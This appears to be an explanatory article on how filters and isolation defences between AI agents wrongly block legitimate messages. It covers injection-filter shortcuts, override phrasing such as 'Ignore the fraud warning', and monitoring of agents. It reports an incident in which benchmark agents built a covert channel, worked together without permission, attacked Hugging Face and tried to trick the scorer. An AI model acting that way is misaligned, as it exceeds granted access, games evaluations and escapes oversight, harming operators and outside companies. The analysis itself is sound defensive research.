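# Unintended censorship and bias when messages between AI agents are filtered or blocked

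## What is being filtered, and what counts as an unintended effect?

An agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps, using tools such as a database or a web browser, or exchanging messages with other agents. Agents that exchange messages while working on a task make up a multi-agent system. Their messages are often ordinary prose and carry findings, requests, objections and files. Operators, the people who run these systems, stop or alter some of the messages to keep out attackers, contain errors and prevent coordination they did not ask for. In doing so, they also stop some messages that are harmless, or even correct and needed.

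Researchers have written far more about the attacks than about the harm that defences do to honest senders. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of the security of multi-agent systems, draws on 197 works. Few studies examine the harm to honest senders directly, so much of the reasoning has to rely on evidence from filters on single models and from human platforms, and on theory.

### One message, three interventions

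Suppose a bank uses five agents to review loan applications. An intake agent reads the applicant's documents and passes them to an income agent, a credit agent and a fraud agent. These three can message one another, and each reports to a decision agent, which recommends approval or refusal. A communication graph shows which agents may send messages to which others. Its nodes are the agents and its directed edges are the permitted channels, so the bank's graph has five nodes and twelve edges. Other systems arrange their agents in a chain, ring, tree or star. Yang and colleagues point out that the arrangement affects how far one agent's influence can travel and which agents become important go-betweens.

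All five agents act on behalf of the bank, which makes the bank their principal. (Yang and colleagues use "principal" for the agents themselves.) The applicant, a baker who wants to buy an oven, has no agent in the system.

The fraud agent finds two different addresses for the bakery and recommends refusal. The income agent agrees. The credit agent then writes to the decision agent: "Ignore the fraud warning. Both addresses are the same shop, because the city renumbered the street last year. Recommend approval." The message is true, and it counts as dissent because it contradicts the view most agents in the group have stated. It also looks like a prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants text that a model will mistake for an instruction.

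A content filter is a rule or model that reads a message and determines whether the system delivers it. A filter that looks for phrases like "ignore the warning" would withhold the credit agent's message. The decision agent would see two reports in favour of refusal and no explanation of the addresses. The filter would still check the credit agent's next message separately.

With isolation, the operator removes the sending agent's channels, which stops all its messages regardless of content. Papers call this edge pruning because it deletes edges from the graph. If a monitor treated the credit agent's disagreement as a sign of tampering and cut it off, the decision agent would lose both the point about the street and the baker's undisputed repayment record.

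Rewriting replaces a message with a converted, summarised or corrected version. A summariser might turn the credit agent's message into "The credit agent notes an address discrepancy and favours approval." A delivery log would show no block, but the summary omits the renumbering, which was the decision agent's only reason to change its mind. Yang and colleagues describe a related security risk, in which each exchange can be valid on its own while translation or summarising loses the origin, purpose or authority that a later decision needs.

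Operators can set any of these up before the agents start, or leave the choice to a mechanism that acts while they work. The graph is usually fixed in advance, as are lists of forbidden phrases, length limits and required formats. Mechanisms that act during the run include a model that scores each message as it arrives and a monitor that cuts an agent off after its third odd report. The bank can read and test a fixed rule before any baker applies, but the information lost to the rule can be harder to see. If the graph had no edge from the credit agent to the decision agent, the credit agent could not send its correction, and the correction would not appear in any record of blocked messages.

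Decisions made during a run can respond to what the agents have said, but they are made under time pressure. Yang and colleagues note that a defence can act only on the part of the system it observes and that, to prevent harm, it must act before the harm becomes irreversible. An operator who takes both constraints seriously will often step in early, on partial evidence, which is likely to lead to some mistakes.

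### Why operators intervene

Operators put controls between agents, though checking only what enters the system would be simpler, because problems can arise as agents communicate. Yang and colleagues collect cases in which checking inputs alone fails. Harmless fragments of a prompt can become harmful once agents combine them. Truthful reports can steer a group toward a false belief. Text from an attacker can pass through several honest agents until it reaches one with the power to act on it.

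In July 2026, a problem arose among OpenAI's own agents, with no outside attacker involved. The company was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw, and it intended each agent to work alone. The benchmark authors estimate that roughly 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited in the specified way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for other routes. They found that they could create directories in the cache of Artifactory, the internal service from which they installed software, and that other agents could read the directory names, so they used the names to send messages.

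Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the result for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main board and more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of these agents later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly hoping to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked.

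Operators who read those figures will want to be able to shut such a channel at once. But that would also have silenced the 500 or so agents that did not join the attack, so it matters what they were writing. Wijk and colleagues don't break down this group, but they report that over 90% of the 533 agents on the board for at least four hours before the attack began quickly took part. Open refusal was therefore rare, and many of the 500 had probably stopped running by then.

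But the board's messages were mixed. In the first hours, most came from agents working together on valid solutions to their tasks, though OpenAI had not allowed them to collaborate. By July 10, most were about ways to trick the scorer. Some posts were warnings. After one agent tried to force a restart of its own environment and stopped posting, others warned against repeating the test. Another agent called for urgent containment after it saw a private key in the logs. A third asked on the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset from a compromised account. It was told not to because that would be social engineering, and it appears to have complied.

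That veto is the clearest example of restraint on the board. It came from the handle 38148C, which matches the agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials and then the first working exploit. Isolating that agent would have removed both the exploit and the veto. The one agent that Wijk and colleagues quote as refusing altogether did so in its private reasoning rather than in a post, so closing the board would not have suppressed that refusal. No agent alerted a human, though between three and six briefly considered it.

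Closing the board would thus have lost little of value. Under OpenAI's own rules, none of the traffic was legitimate, because the agents had no permission to communicate. The incident is good evidence of why operators want strong controls, but it doesn't show how often such controls block legitimate messages.

OpenAI had wiped an earlier board only days before, when its security team rebuilt Artifactory after the agents' activity caused an outage on July 4. According to OpenAI, clearing the message board was a side effect of the rebuild, which removed every message regardless of content. OpenAI restarted its experiments on July 7, and agents were posting again by the next evening. CyberScoop traces the practice to an innocent request on May 12, when an agent that could not reach a file of protein sequences left a note asking whether any other agent had a copy.

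### Counting the mistakes

A message is legitimate if the system's task and rules allow it and it does not help an attack. A legitimate message can still be incorrect. A false block occurs when an intervention stops a legitimate message.

The investigators of the July incident seem to have run into something close to an unintended effect of filtering. They used an OpenAI model to analyse the agents' transcripts, and they report that classifiers meant to catch cyber-attack content caused them problems at first. OpenAI gave them access to the model without the classifiers, and they call this access crucial to their work. Those classifiers govern the use of a single model, not the traffic between agents, so the episode is only an analogy for filtering in a multi-agent system. But it shows the basic pattern, which is that an analysis of an attack contains much of the same text as the attack.

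The false positive rate is the share of all legitimate messages that a defence wrongly flags:

false positive rate = legitimate messages flagged ÷ all legitimate messages

Readers easily confuse a filter's false positive rate, which is the share of legitimate messages it blocks, with the share of blocked messages that were legitimate. The second figure can be far higher. Suppose a bank's agents send 1,000 messages in a week, of which 20 carry an attacker's instructions. A filter with a false positive rate of 5% blocks 49 of the 980 legitimate messages. If it also blocks 18 of the 20 bad ones, nearly three quarters of the 67 blocked messages were legitimate.

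A low rate of wrongful blocking also adds up over a long exchange. If a loan application takes 40 legitimate messages, and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrongly stopped by the filter, the application has about a 33% chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) of losing at least one message.

When a defence isolates agents, the natural unit is the agent, and the rate is the share of honest agents that the defence cuts off. This rate can't be compared directly with a rate per message, because wrongly flagging one of the bank's five agents could remove a fifth of the traffic or more.

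Testers can measure either rate most cleanly in an attack-free run, a test of a defence with no attacker present. Every flag is then an error, so testers don't have to decide which messages were malicious. The same runs also measure benign utility, which is how well the system does its ordinary task when nobody is attacking it. The bank could run 200 old applications with known right answers, once with the filter on and once with it off. If the agents get 180 right without the filter and 176 with it, the filter has lowered benign utility by two percentage points.

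Neither measure can replace the other. Agents often repeat one another, so a filter may stop many legitimate messages while benign utility barely changes, because the decision agent gets the same facts from a second source. Another filter may stop very few messages but still cause an error because one of them was the sentence about the renumbered street. Benign utility is also an average over cases, so it would be the same whether the four extra errors fell on four unrelated applicants or on four bakers from one district.

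### Censorship and bias without a censor

For agent systems, it makes sense to define censorship as the suppression of legitimate content, whatever the intent. This is broader than the everyday meaning, which implies that someone wants the content suppressed. A keyword list that blocks the credit agent's correction therefore censors it, even though everyone at the bank would have wanted to read it.

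Bias is a systematic tilt, either in whose content an intervention stops or in the outcomes it produces. If the bank's filter wrongly stopped 2% of messages that quote applicants writing in standard English and 6% of messages that quote everyone else, the second group's words would be less likely to get through, even if the overall error rate was low. The filter could also bias outcomes. Fraudsters want loans approved, so a filter built to catch manipulation might become more likely to stop messages that argue for approval. The bank would then refuse more people than it should, even if the filter stopped the same share of every agent's messages and of messages about every group of applicants.

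Censorship in the wide sense can occur without bias. A filter with random errors might block a credit report one day and a fraud report the next, which is wasteful but favours nobody in the long run.

In deliberate censorship, the operator chooses what to suppress. If a bank forbids its agents to mention a competitor's lower rates, a filter that blocks those mentions is working as the bank intended, and counting errors against the bank's own rule would not reveal a problem. A person who never hears about the lower rate may be just as badly off as someone harmed by a mistaken block, but a better filter would not help, because the objection is to the policy. The distinction between deliberate and unintended effects is less clear when an operator measures a bias in its filter but leaves it there because a fix would cost money. The bias began as an accident, but it is hard to keep calling it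 one once the operator has decided not to fix it.

### One operator or many principals

One party runs the bank's entire system. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) describes such systems as closed, with a single plane of control over all the agents, unlike open systems, where agents by different developers find one another and work together. A single operator can in principle read every message, restore a blocked one and run the case again without the filter. It can also decide what counts as legitimate, because the task is its own. In practice, its control may be incomplete. OpenAI ran all the agents in the July incident, but they used a channel it had not sanctioned.

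Companies are now building protocols for the open network. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a traveller whose agent arranges a trip with the agents of hotel and train companies. Google's Agent-to-Agent Protocol, released in April 2025, is meant to make such exchanges possible. Operators have reason to be wary here too. The survey's list of risks when agents communicate across organisations includes leaks of private data, agents that pose as other agents, and floods of requests that put a service out of action. Impersonation can lead an operator to isolate an honest agent for something another agent sent in its name. Messages can also go out under the wrong name by accident. On the July board, one agent admitted that it had mistakenly posted under another's handle and set off an action as a result.

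Suppose the baker also has an agent, which approaches several banks and tells one that a rival has offered better terms. The bank's filter blocks the message as attempted manipulation, but the baker would call it bargaining. They have no shared task that settles who is right, and without an agreed list of legitimate messages, there is no agreed false positive rate. The network's membership is also unsettled. Yang and colleagues observe that when agents can join or multiply during a run, a guarantee that a defence works up to a certain fraction of malicious agents depends on who counts as a participant. Wider monitoring would help trace what went wrong, but on their account it also requires more trust and may concentrate sensitive information in the hands of whoever does the monitoring. In an open network, the parties would have to agree on who that is.

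The bank also has a reason to repair a filter that wrongly blocks its own credit agent, because the error leads to a worse lending decision. If the filter wrongly blocks the baker's agent, the bank may never notice, and the harm falls on the baker unless she takes her business to another bank.

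## Why do filters that read messages stop legitimate ones?

A content filter usually receives only the text of a message. The bank's filter has no record of what the decision agent asked for, and it can't check whether the city renumbered the bakery's street. It has to classify the message by its wording, and attacks and legitimate messages often use the same wording.

### From text to a score to a block

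Many filters against prompt injection are small language models that developers have trained to sort text into two classes. The model splits a message into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes one number for "injection" and another for "safe". If these numbers are a and b, the filter's score is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − a))

The score is 0.5 when the two numbers are equal and approaches 1 as a exceeds b by more. The system withholds a message if its score is above a threshold, often 0.5. At that threshold, a message that scores 0.49 is delivered unchanged and one that scores 0.51 is withheld. Operators can raise the threshold, but then more attacks get through. Larger filters, often called guard models, output their verdict as a word, and their score is the probability of "unsafe" relative to "safe".

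Developers train a filter by showing it thousands of messages labelled as attacks or harmless and adjusting it until its scores match the labels. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the filter can use any pattern that separates the two classes in the training set, including a single word. Suppose "ignore" occurs in 30% of the attacks in a training set and in 0.1% of the harmless texts. The word then multiplies the odds of an attack by 300, and a filter that relies on it will rarely be wrong in training. At a bank where agents correct one another's figures every day, "ignore" might occur in 5% of harmless messages. It would then multiply the odds by only 6, but the filter would still score the word as it did in training. Researchers call this kind of pattern a shortcut.

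Lek and colleagues exposed shortcuts in several guard models by revealing prompts to them a tenth at a time and recomputing the score at each step. The scores often jumped from near zero to near certainty when a short fragment appeared. In a harmless prompt that mentioned credit card details, moving that mention elsewhere in the text could reverse the verdict.

### Trigger words

Filters can label harmless sentences malicious when the sentences contain words common in prompt injections. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, October 2024) was the first paper to describe this tendency fully, and it called the problem over-defence. Li and Liu built a test set called NotInject to measure it.

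Li and Liu ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of ordinary requests, and picked out those that ranked much higher among the attacks. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, removed words with no particular link to attacks. Three people with security expertise then rated how often attacks contain each remaining word, on a five-point scale from rarely to frequently, and the researchers kept words with an average above 3. GPT-4o-mini used these trigger words to write 339 harmless sentences, 113 each with one, two and three trigger words. Li and Liu checked the sentences with a model and then by hand.

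None of the sentences in NotInject contains an attack, so every flag is an error. A filter that never flagged anything would get a perfect score, so a NotInject score means little unless the filter is also tested on real attacks.

Meta's PromptGuard caught 97% of the attacks in Li and Liu's tests but let through only 3 of the 339 harmless sentences. ProtectAI v2, the best open filter they compared with their own, flagged 24% of the harmless sentences with one trigger word and 54% of those with three. It flagged under 3% of the harmless texts in PINT, a general benchmark for injection filters, so an operator who tested it only on such texts would not have discovered the problem.

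Li and Liu also examined ProtectAI v2's attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes to the model's representation of the text. When the filter processed the question "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?", most of the weight went to "ignore", and the filter classified the question as an injection. The credit agent's "Ignore the fraud warning" uses the word in the same way.

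Lek and colleagues caution that where a model attends may differ from what changes its score, so attention is suggestive evidence at best. Li and Liu also tested their own filter, also called InjecGuard, more directly by feeding it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't carry out an attack, so any token the filter flagged had become a trigger by itself.

They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences around the flagged tokens and retrained the filter from scratch. Its accuracy on NotInject rose from 64% to 87%, and it caught slightly more attacks than before. Accuracy had earlier fallen from 75% to 64% when they added 435 attacks in formats such as email, JSON and log files to a training set of roughly 76,000 texts. Developers who respond to each new attack by adding examples of it to the training data may therefore also cause more false blocks.

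Lek and colleagues ran NotInject on current guard models in September 2026. The table shows the share of harmless sentences each filter flagged. The 2024 figures come from Li and Liu.

| Filter | Built or prompted to detect | Tested | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | injections | 2024 | 23.89% | 52.21% | 53.98% |
| GPT-4o | injections | 2024 | 4.42% | 14.16% | 21.24% |
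| InjecGuard | injections | 2024 | 8.85% | 10.62% | 18.58% |
| Granite Guardian | harmful content | 2026 | 1.77% | 5.31% | 10.62% |
| Qwen3Guard | harmful content | 2026 | 0% | 0.88% | 3.54% |
| Llama Guard 3 | harmful content | 2024 and 2026 | 0% | 0% | 0.88% |
| LLaDA-Guard | harmful content | 2026 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Granite's errors rise from 2 to 12 in 113 sentences as trigger words accumulate, while LLaDA-Guard, which Lek and colleagues built, makes none. LLaDA-Guard masks parts of a text and compares how well it can reconstruct them when it assumes the text is safe and when it assumes the text is unsafe. Every word contributes to the score, which should make it harder for one word to decide the outcome.

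The guards with low rates in the table look for violence, hate and similar content, and a sentence about ignoring a warning contains none. Their rates therefore don't show that injection filters have mostly overcome the problem since 2024. Llama Guard 3 had the same error rates in both years, and it caught only 28% of injections in Li and Liu's tests. LLaDA-Guard had a clean result on this test, but it flagged about 12% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito.

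### The same words in a different setting

Error rates also depend on what a message is about. In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) put trigger words from NotInject into harmless requests to six kinds of assistant, covering shares, films, Python code, travel, Covid and shopping. ProtectAI v2 flagged 27% of the Python requests and 82% of the travel requests. GPT-4o, prompted to act as a filter, flagged between 3% and 13%, depending on the topic. If these results carry over to agents, testing a filter on a coding agent's messages would be a poor way to predict its error rate for an agent that handles travel. Rates may also differ between languages and social groups.

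The study's most extreme figures are hard to trust. InjecGuard flagged under 1% of the harmless Python requests but 98% to 100% of those in the other five fields, where it also missed 98% to 100% of the attacks. Swapping its two labels would make the results in those five fields almost perfect, so a plausible explanation is that the evaluation mixed them up. The same may have happened with another filter, Fmops, which flagged nothing in *CAPTURE*, although Li and Liu found that it flagged 94% of NotInject. ProtectAI v2's results show no such reversal, which makes the contrast between Python and travel more credible. However, GPT-4o wrote the requests, and some are so stilted that a real user would be unlikely to send them.

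A filter can also flag a safe message because of its context. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe replies with a safe prompt and then an unsafe one, and asked guard models to judge only the reply. With the unsafe prompt, the share of replies flagged rose by 31 percentage points for WildGuard, 42 for Qwen3Guard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. It hardly changed for two guards with separate templates for prompts and replies. Between agents, this kind of error could block an honest agent's answer to an attacker, even if the answer was a refusal.

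### What the errors cost an agent

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much work an agent fails to finish, which rates per sentence don't show. Its 97 tasks had a single agent use tools for email, Slack, banking and travel. A ProtectAI filter between the tools and the agent read everything the tools returned, such as an email or a list of transactions, and the system aborted the run if the filter flagged any of it.

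With no attacker present, the filter cut the share of tasks GPT-4o solved from 69.0% to 41.5%, so the agent failed about two in five of the tasks it would otherwise have solved. Protection doesn't have to cause a loss this large, since several other defences in the same study raised that share, including one that repeated the user's request after each tool call. The result is from 2024 and covers one agent with an early filter.

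Zhuowen Liu (not the Liu who co-wrote *InjecGuard*) made newer measurements on the same benchmark in *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026). Liu ran the correct tool calls for each of the 97 tasks in an environment without attacks, then gave the resulting 339 harmless outputs to fifteen filters. A task counted as blocked if a filter flagged any of its outputs.

ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the outputs, enough to stop 69.1% of the tasks, though it had flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages. One version of Meta's newer Prompt Guard 2 flagged 0.6% of the outputs, and the other flagged none. Horizon-Labs, a 2026 filter trained on the kind of text that agents receive, also flagged none, and it caught the most attacks when Liu set every filter to a false positive rate of 1%. High error rates are therefore avoidable, at least on this benchmark.

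Liu's count of blocked tasks comes from a fixed list of calls with no live agent, so it doesn't measure benign utility and can overstate the loss. A live agent may reach the answer by a route that avoids the flagged output. If a filter really stopped 69.1% of tasks, an agent could finish at most 30.9%, which is less than the 41.5% that GPT-4o finished with a ProtectAI filter in 2024.

The filter that Li and Liu built to fix over-defence, later renamed PIGuard, also did badly. It flagged 29.5% of the outputs and would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks. It gave the maximum score, 1.00, to a banking tool's confirmation, "Password updated."

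That confirmation contains no instructions. Liu attributes such errors to the form of the text, because tools return records with field names and punctuation, while developers had trained most of the older filters on prose. On a related set of outputs, removing the field names cut PIGuard's false positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7%, and PIGuard still caught about as many attacks. Li and Liu's extra training examples may have contributed, because they included 435 attacks in formats such as JSON and log files but no matching set of harmless texts. PIGuard could therefore have learned to treat the format itself as a sign of attack. Retraining on harmless sentences with trigger words would not have corrected that.

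### Why messages between agents are a hard case

Harmless tool outputs mostly report facts, but many ordinary messages between agents are instructions. An agent that coordinates others assigns work, withdraws assignments and corrects mistakes. At the bank, the decision agent might write "Ignore the earlier figure and rerun the query", or "Drop the credit check and send me the applicant's statements first." An attacker who had taken over the decision agent could send the same words.

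A filter for documents can treat any instruction as suspect, on the assumption that a bank statement, for example, should not contain instructions for an agent. If an operator applied that rule to messages that delegate work between agents, it would block legitimate tasks, because assigning a task means giving an instruction. The rule is doubtful even for documents. According to *AgentDyn* (2026), most instructions that agents find in web pages and emails are harmless and useful, such as a request to log in before paying, yet benchmarks rarely include them. If so, tests on those benchmarks leave out many of the texts that filters are most likely to stop by mistake.

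Whether an instruction is legitimate often depends on facts outside the message. An experiment in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) used two versions of a professional email that differed in one clause. One version claimed an authority that the user might not have granted. Whether the agent should send what the email asked for depended on how much the user had delegated to it. Prompt Guard 2, which makes few errors on tool outputs, told the versions apart with an AUROC of 0.59. AUROC is the probability that a filter scores a randomly chosen bad example above a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5.

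One response is to have the filter check whether an instruction conflicts with the agent's task. *AlignSentinel* (2026) describes a detector that sorts text into three classes: no instruction, an instruction that fits the task, and an instruction that conflicts with it. The paper reports almost no errors for this detector in its own tests, and an extremely high false positive rate on direct injections for DataSentinel, an earlier detector. But giving a filter more context is not enough on its own. When Liu added the user's request to the input of Sheltron, a small 2026 filter, its false positive rate on customer-service tool outputs rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. Sheltron's documentation does not describe this use, so the filter may not have been trained for it.

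Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, give a false positive rate of 2.3% for a filter in a multi-agent system, where such figures are rare. The system's six agents analyse company filings, and every message passes through a classifier that separates instructions from data. A typical run has 15 messages between agents, so if errors were independent, about 29% of runs would lose at least one legitimate message. They mention the rate among their limitations and report no test of how well the system works when it isn't under attack. They also don't explain how the classifier treats the coordinating agent's assignments, which are meant to be instructions.

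The claim that delegation is especially prone to false blocks is still an inference. It rests on invented examples, tests with sentences written to contain trigger words, and experiments with emails and tool outputs. None of this evidence comes from counting false blocks in a log of real delegation messages. Filters might even make fewer errors on delegation, because a company's own agents tend to send similar messages in fixed formats, and Liu's results suggest that filters do much better on text that resembles their training examples. For example, a filter that a bank trained on its own agents' assignments might let "ignore the earlier figure" through.

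### When attacks are rare

As the bank's week of 1,000 messages showed, most of what a filter stops can be legitimate. The share depends heavily on how common attacks are. Suppose 1% of 10,000 messages are malicious, and a filter catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 3% of the rest. It stops 95 malicious and 297 legitimate messages, so about 76% of what it stops is legitimate, even though a vendor could accurately describe it as 95% effective. With the same filter, the legitimate share would be about 22% if one message in ten were malicious and 97% if one in a thousand were. At the original 1%, the filter would have to wrongly flag less than about 0.96% of legitimate messages before most of the messages it stopped were malicious.

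The scores can be misread in the same way. Lek and colleagues convert their model's output into a probability by assuming that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. A score of 0.95 then means that the text is 19 times as likely to be unsafe as safe. If only 1% of the traffic is malicious, a message with that score has about a 16% chance of being an attack (odds of 19 to 99). An operator who treated the score as near certainty would be wrong about five times out of six.

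When attacks are rare, a test with no errors is also less reassuring. LLaDA-Guard made no errors on NotInject's 339 sentences, and Horizon-Labs made none on Liu's 339 tool outputs. But a filter with a true false positive rate of 0.9% would have about a one in twenty chance of making no errors on 339 independent legitimate examples. In the traffic above, that filter would stop 89 legitimate messages, nearly as many as the 95 attacks.

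## Why do defences that isolate suspicious agents silence honest ones?

Because isolation stops everything an agent sends, a defence that uses it has to judge the agent as well as the message. It can't observe whether an agent means harm, so it relies on signs such as whether the agent's messages resemble those of known attackers, how far they differ from the rest of the group's, whether other agents agree with them, and how highly another model rates them. An honest agent can score badly on any of these.

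### The case for cutting agents off

One bad agent can mislead a whole group, because each agent it persuades may pass the error on. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured this in groups that discussed test questions over several rounds, with some agents instructed to spread misinformation. In randomly connected groups running on the model DeepSeek-V3, the share of agents that behaved maliciously or incorrectly rose from 24% at the start to 76% after three rounds of messages about commonsense questions. When the paper's defence, also called G-Safeguard, cut off the agents it flagged as suspicious, the share after three rounds was 32%.

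*BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports similar tests on GPT-4o-mini with three compromised agents in each group. The table shows the attack success rate after three rounds for prompt injection on commonsense questions and for attacks through the agents' tools.

| Communication graph | Injection: no defence | BlindGuard | G-Safeguard | Tool attack: no defence | BlindGuard | G-Safeguard |
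|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 42.3% | 23.7% | 19.3% | 48.0% | 16.4% | 10.2% |
| Tree | 33.0% | 24.0% | 18.7% | 45.1% | 12.5% | 4.8% |
| Star | 50.3% | 22.0% | 19.3% | 43.6% | 12.6% | 6.9% |
| Random | 42.0% | 30.0% | 19.0% | 39.8% | 17.7% | 5.1% |

In the star network, where every message passes through one central agent, the injection attack's success rate without a defence rose from 33% after the first round to 50% after the third. With BlindGuard, it rose from 19% to 22%. BlindGuard helped less on school maths problems, where the attack rarely worked even without a defence. Wang and colleagues also count ordinary wrong answers in the success rate, so some of the failures that remain under a defence are not caused by the attackers.

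An operator might accept a few wrongly isolated agents for gains this large, but isolation doesn't always help. When the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, tool attacks succeeded more often with G-Safeguard than without it in all four graphs. In the star graph, for example, they succeeded 25% of the time with it and 17% without. The defence may have cut off honest agents whose messages would have kept others from being misled, though chance differences between runs could also explain the rise.

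### From a message to a removed channel

Both defences start from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

At the end of each round, G-Safeguard computes an embedding (a list of numbers) for each agent from everything the agent has written so far, and one for each channel from the messages that have passed along it. A graph neural network, which treats agents as nodes and channels as edges, then updates each agent's embedding several times, each time mixing in the embeddings of the agents that send it messages. The final embedding therefore reflects the agent's context as well as its own words. The network uses this embedding to compute the probability that the agent is under attack, and for the next round G-Safeguard removes the outgoing channels of the agents it classifies as risky.

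Wang and colleagues chose the attackers in the training conversations themselves, so they could label every agent correctly. If honest agents in those conversations also disagreed or made mistakes, the network could have learned how an honest dissenter differs from an attacker. But what it learns may apply only to the kind of attack used in training. When Miao and colleagues trained and tested G-Safeguard on the same kind of attack, it almost always ranked attackers as more suspicious than honest agents, with AUROC values of 0.94 or more. When they trained it on injected prompts and tested it on poisoned memories, in which an attacker plants false records in an agent's memory, the values fell to between 0.60 and 0.64. This means that if you paired an honest agent with an attacker, G-Safeguard would rank the honest agent as more suspicious roughly two times in five.

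BlindGuard trains only on normal conversations, so it needs no labelled attackers. A small neural network builds a representation of each agent by combining the embedding of its response with a weighted sum of its neighbours' embeddings and the average embedding of the whole group. During training, BlindGuard adds noise to the embeddings of randomly chosen honest agents to imitate an attack. It then adjusts the network so that the representations of the unaltered agents become more alike and those of the altered agents move away from them.

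This training could teach BlindGuard not to flag the disagreements common in normal conversations, because it groups all the untouched agents together, including any dissenters. However, the imitation attackers differ from the untouched agents only in the content of their embeddings, so BlindGuard learns to detect unusual content but has no examples from which to learn why an agent might produce it.

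BlindGuard then removes a flagged agent's channels. Miao and colleagues describe this step as bidirectional, which would mean cutting both what the agent sends and what it receives, but their equation removes only the outgoing channels. If the bank cut only the credit agent's outgoing channels, the agent could still read the fraud agent's reports and correct its own view, but it couldn't tell anyone about the street. Cutting the incoming channels too would stop it from learning from the others.

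BlindGuard's algorithm builds its final answer from the responses of all the agents, for instance by majority vote, so an isolated agent seems to keep its vote and lose only the chance to persuade the others. The bank's agents don't vote, so the credit agent would lose all its influence if it were isolated.

### Distance from the group

BlindGuard's anomaly score is the negative of an agent's average similarity to all N agents, including itself:

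score of agent i = −(1 ÷ N) × [sim(i, 1) + sim(i, 2) + … + sim(i, N)]

Here sim is the cosine similarity of two representations, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. An agent's similarity to itself is always 1. A higher score means the agent is more suspicious.

Suppose four agents have a similarity of 0.9 to one another and 0.3 to a fifth. The scores are

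each of the four: −(1 + 3 × 0.9 + 0.3) ÷ 5 = −0.80

the fifth: −(1 + 4 × 0.3) ÷ 5 = −0.44

The fifth agent has the highest score, so BlindGuard flags it first, whether or not it is right. It could be an attacker or the credit agent with the only correct explanation of the two addresses. It could even be the last honest agent in the group, after an attacker has won over the other three.

If two agents share the minority view, with a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.3 to the other three, they score −0.56 and the majority scores −0.68. The gap is 0.12, compared with 0.36 when only one agent holds the minority view. The score therefore penalises an agent most when it stands alone, as agents with information that no other agent has often do.

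An attacker who understands the score can try to sound like the group. Miao and colleagues tested this by giving attackers the correct answer and telling them to imitate its reasoning while arguing for a wrong one. BlindGuard ranked these attackers about as well as ordinary ones, with AUROC between 0.76 and 0.84. This is encouraging for the defence, but it doesn't help honest dissenters, who have no reason to disguise their disagreement.

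### Honest agents that BlindGuard flagged

Miao and colleagues analysed some of BlindGuard's errors on a problem where agents had to work out the chance that a boy would have to hand in his homework the next day. Some honest agents set out their calculation in an unusual format or added an assumption of their own, such as a 50% chance that a substitute teacher would collect the homework. BlindGuard flagged them because their responses differed from the group's usual way of reasoning.

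It missed some malicious agents on the same question. These stayed on topic and added plausible caveats, such as that substitutes often still collect homework or that much depends on the teacher's mood. Both honest and malicious agents had brought in considerations from outside the problem, but the malicious ones stayed closer to the group's language. An agent's style can therefore affect whether it is isolated, regardless of its honesty. This is a single question, chosen to illustrate failures, so it doesn't show how often they happen.

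In the second case, the agents were connected in a star, so the outer agents could communicate only through the central one. They were answering a multiple-choice question about where an aristocratic fox hunter might live. BlindGuard flagged the central agent, which was honest, and removed its outgoing channels. This mistake stopped the attack, because the central agent could no longer pass on the misleading content that an outer agent controlled by the attacker had already sent it.

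The defence also stopped all other messages from reaching the outer agents. A star of eight agents has fourteen one-way channels, seven into the centre and seven out of it. Once the defence has removed the outgoing seven, the outer agents receive nothing, and the centre can't forward the messages they send. A low attack success rate makes this look like a good outcome because the rate doesn't count the legitimate messages that were lost. If the centre had been about to correct the outer agents, wrongly isolating it would have left their error in place.

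### A fixed number or a threshold

In most of their tests, Miao and colleagues had each method flag the three agents with the highest scores, because they had compromised exactly three. They preferred a fixed number partly because some older methods gave every agent a high score, so a simple threshold might have isolated nearly the whole group. Since a method in this setup must flag three agents, it isolates one honest agent for every attacker it misses. In a group of eight, a method that misses one attacker isolates one of the five honest agents, a false positive rate of 20%.

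Outside an experiment, the operator doesn't know how many attackers there are, but the method always isolates three agents. If one of eight agents is malicious and the method finds it, two honest agents are isolated too. If none is malicious, all three isolated agents are honest, a false positive rate of 37.5% however good the ranking is. At the bank, isolating three agents would leave only two able to send messages. BlindGuard caused almost no loss of accuracy in attack-free runs, but a group can lose several agents that agreed with the rest and still reach the right answer.

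Isolating fewer agents spares honest ones but misses more attackers. When Miao and colleagues cut the number isolated from three to two, the success rate of injected prompts on exam questions rose from 20% to 27% in the star-shaped network.

A threshold flags every agent whose score exceeds a set level, so it can in principle flag no one. Miao and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.5 protected chains and trees about as well as flagging a fixed number of agents. Against poisoned memories, the threshold did worse in star and random graphs, where attacks succeeded 15.7% and 15.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% and 8.7% with the fixed number. An operator who expects attacks to be rare may reasonably accept this weaker protection in order to leave honest groups alone.

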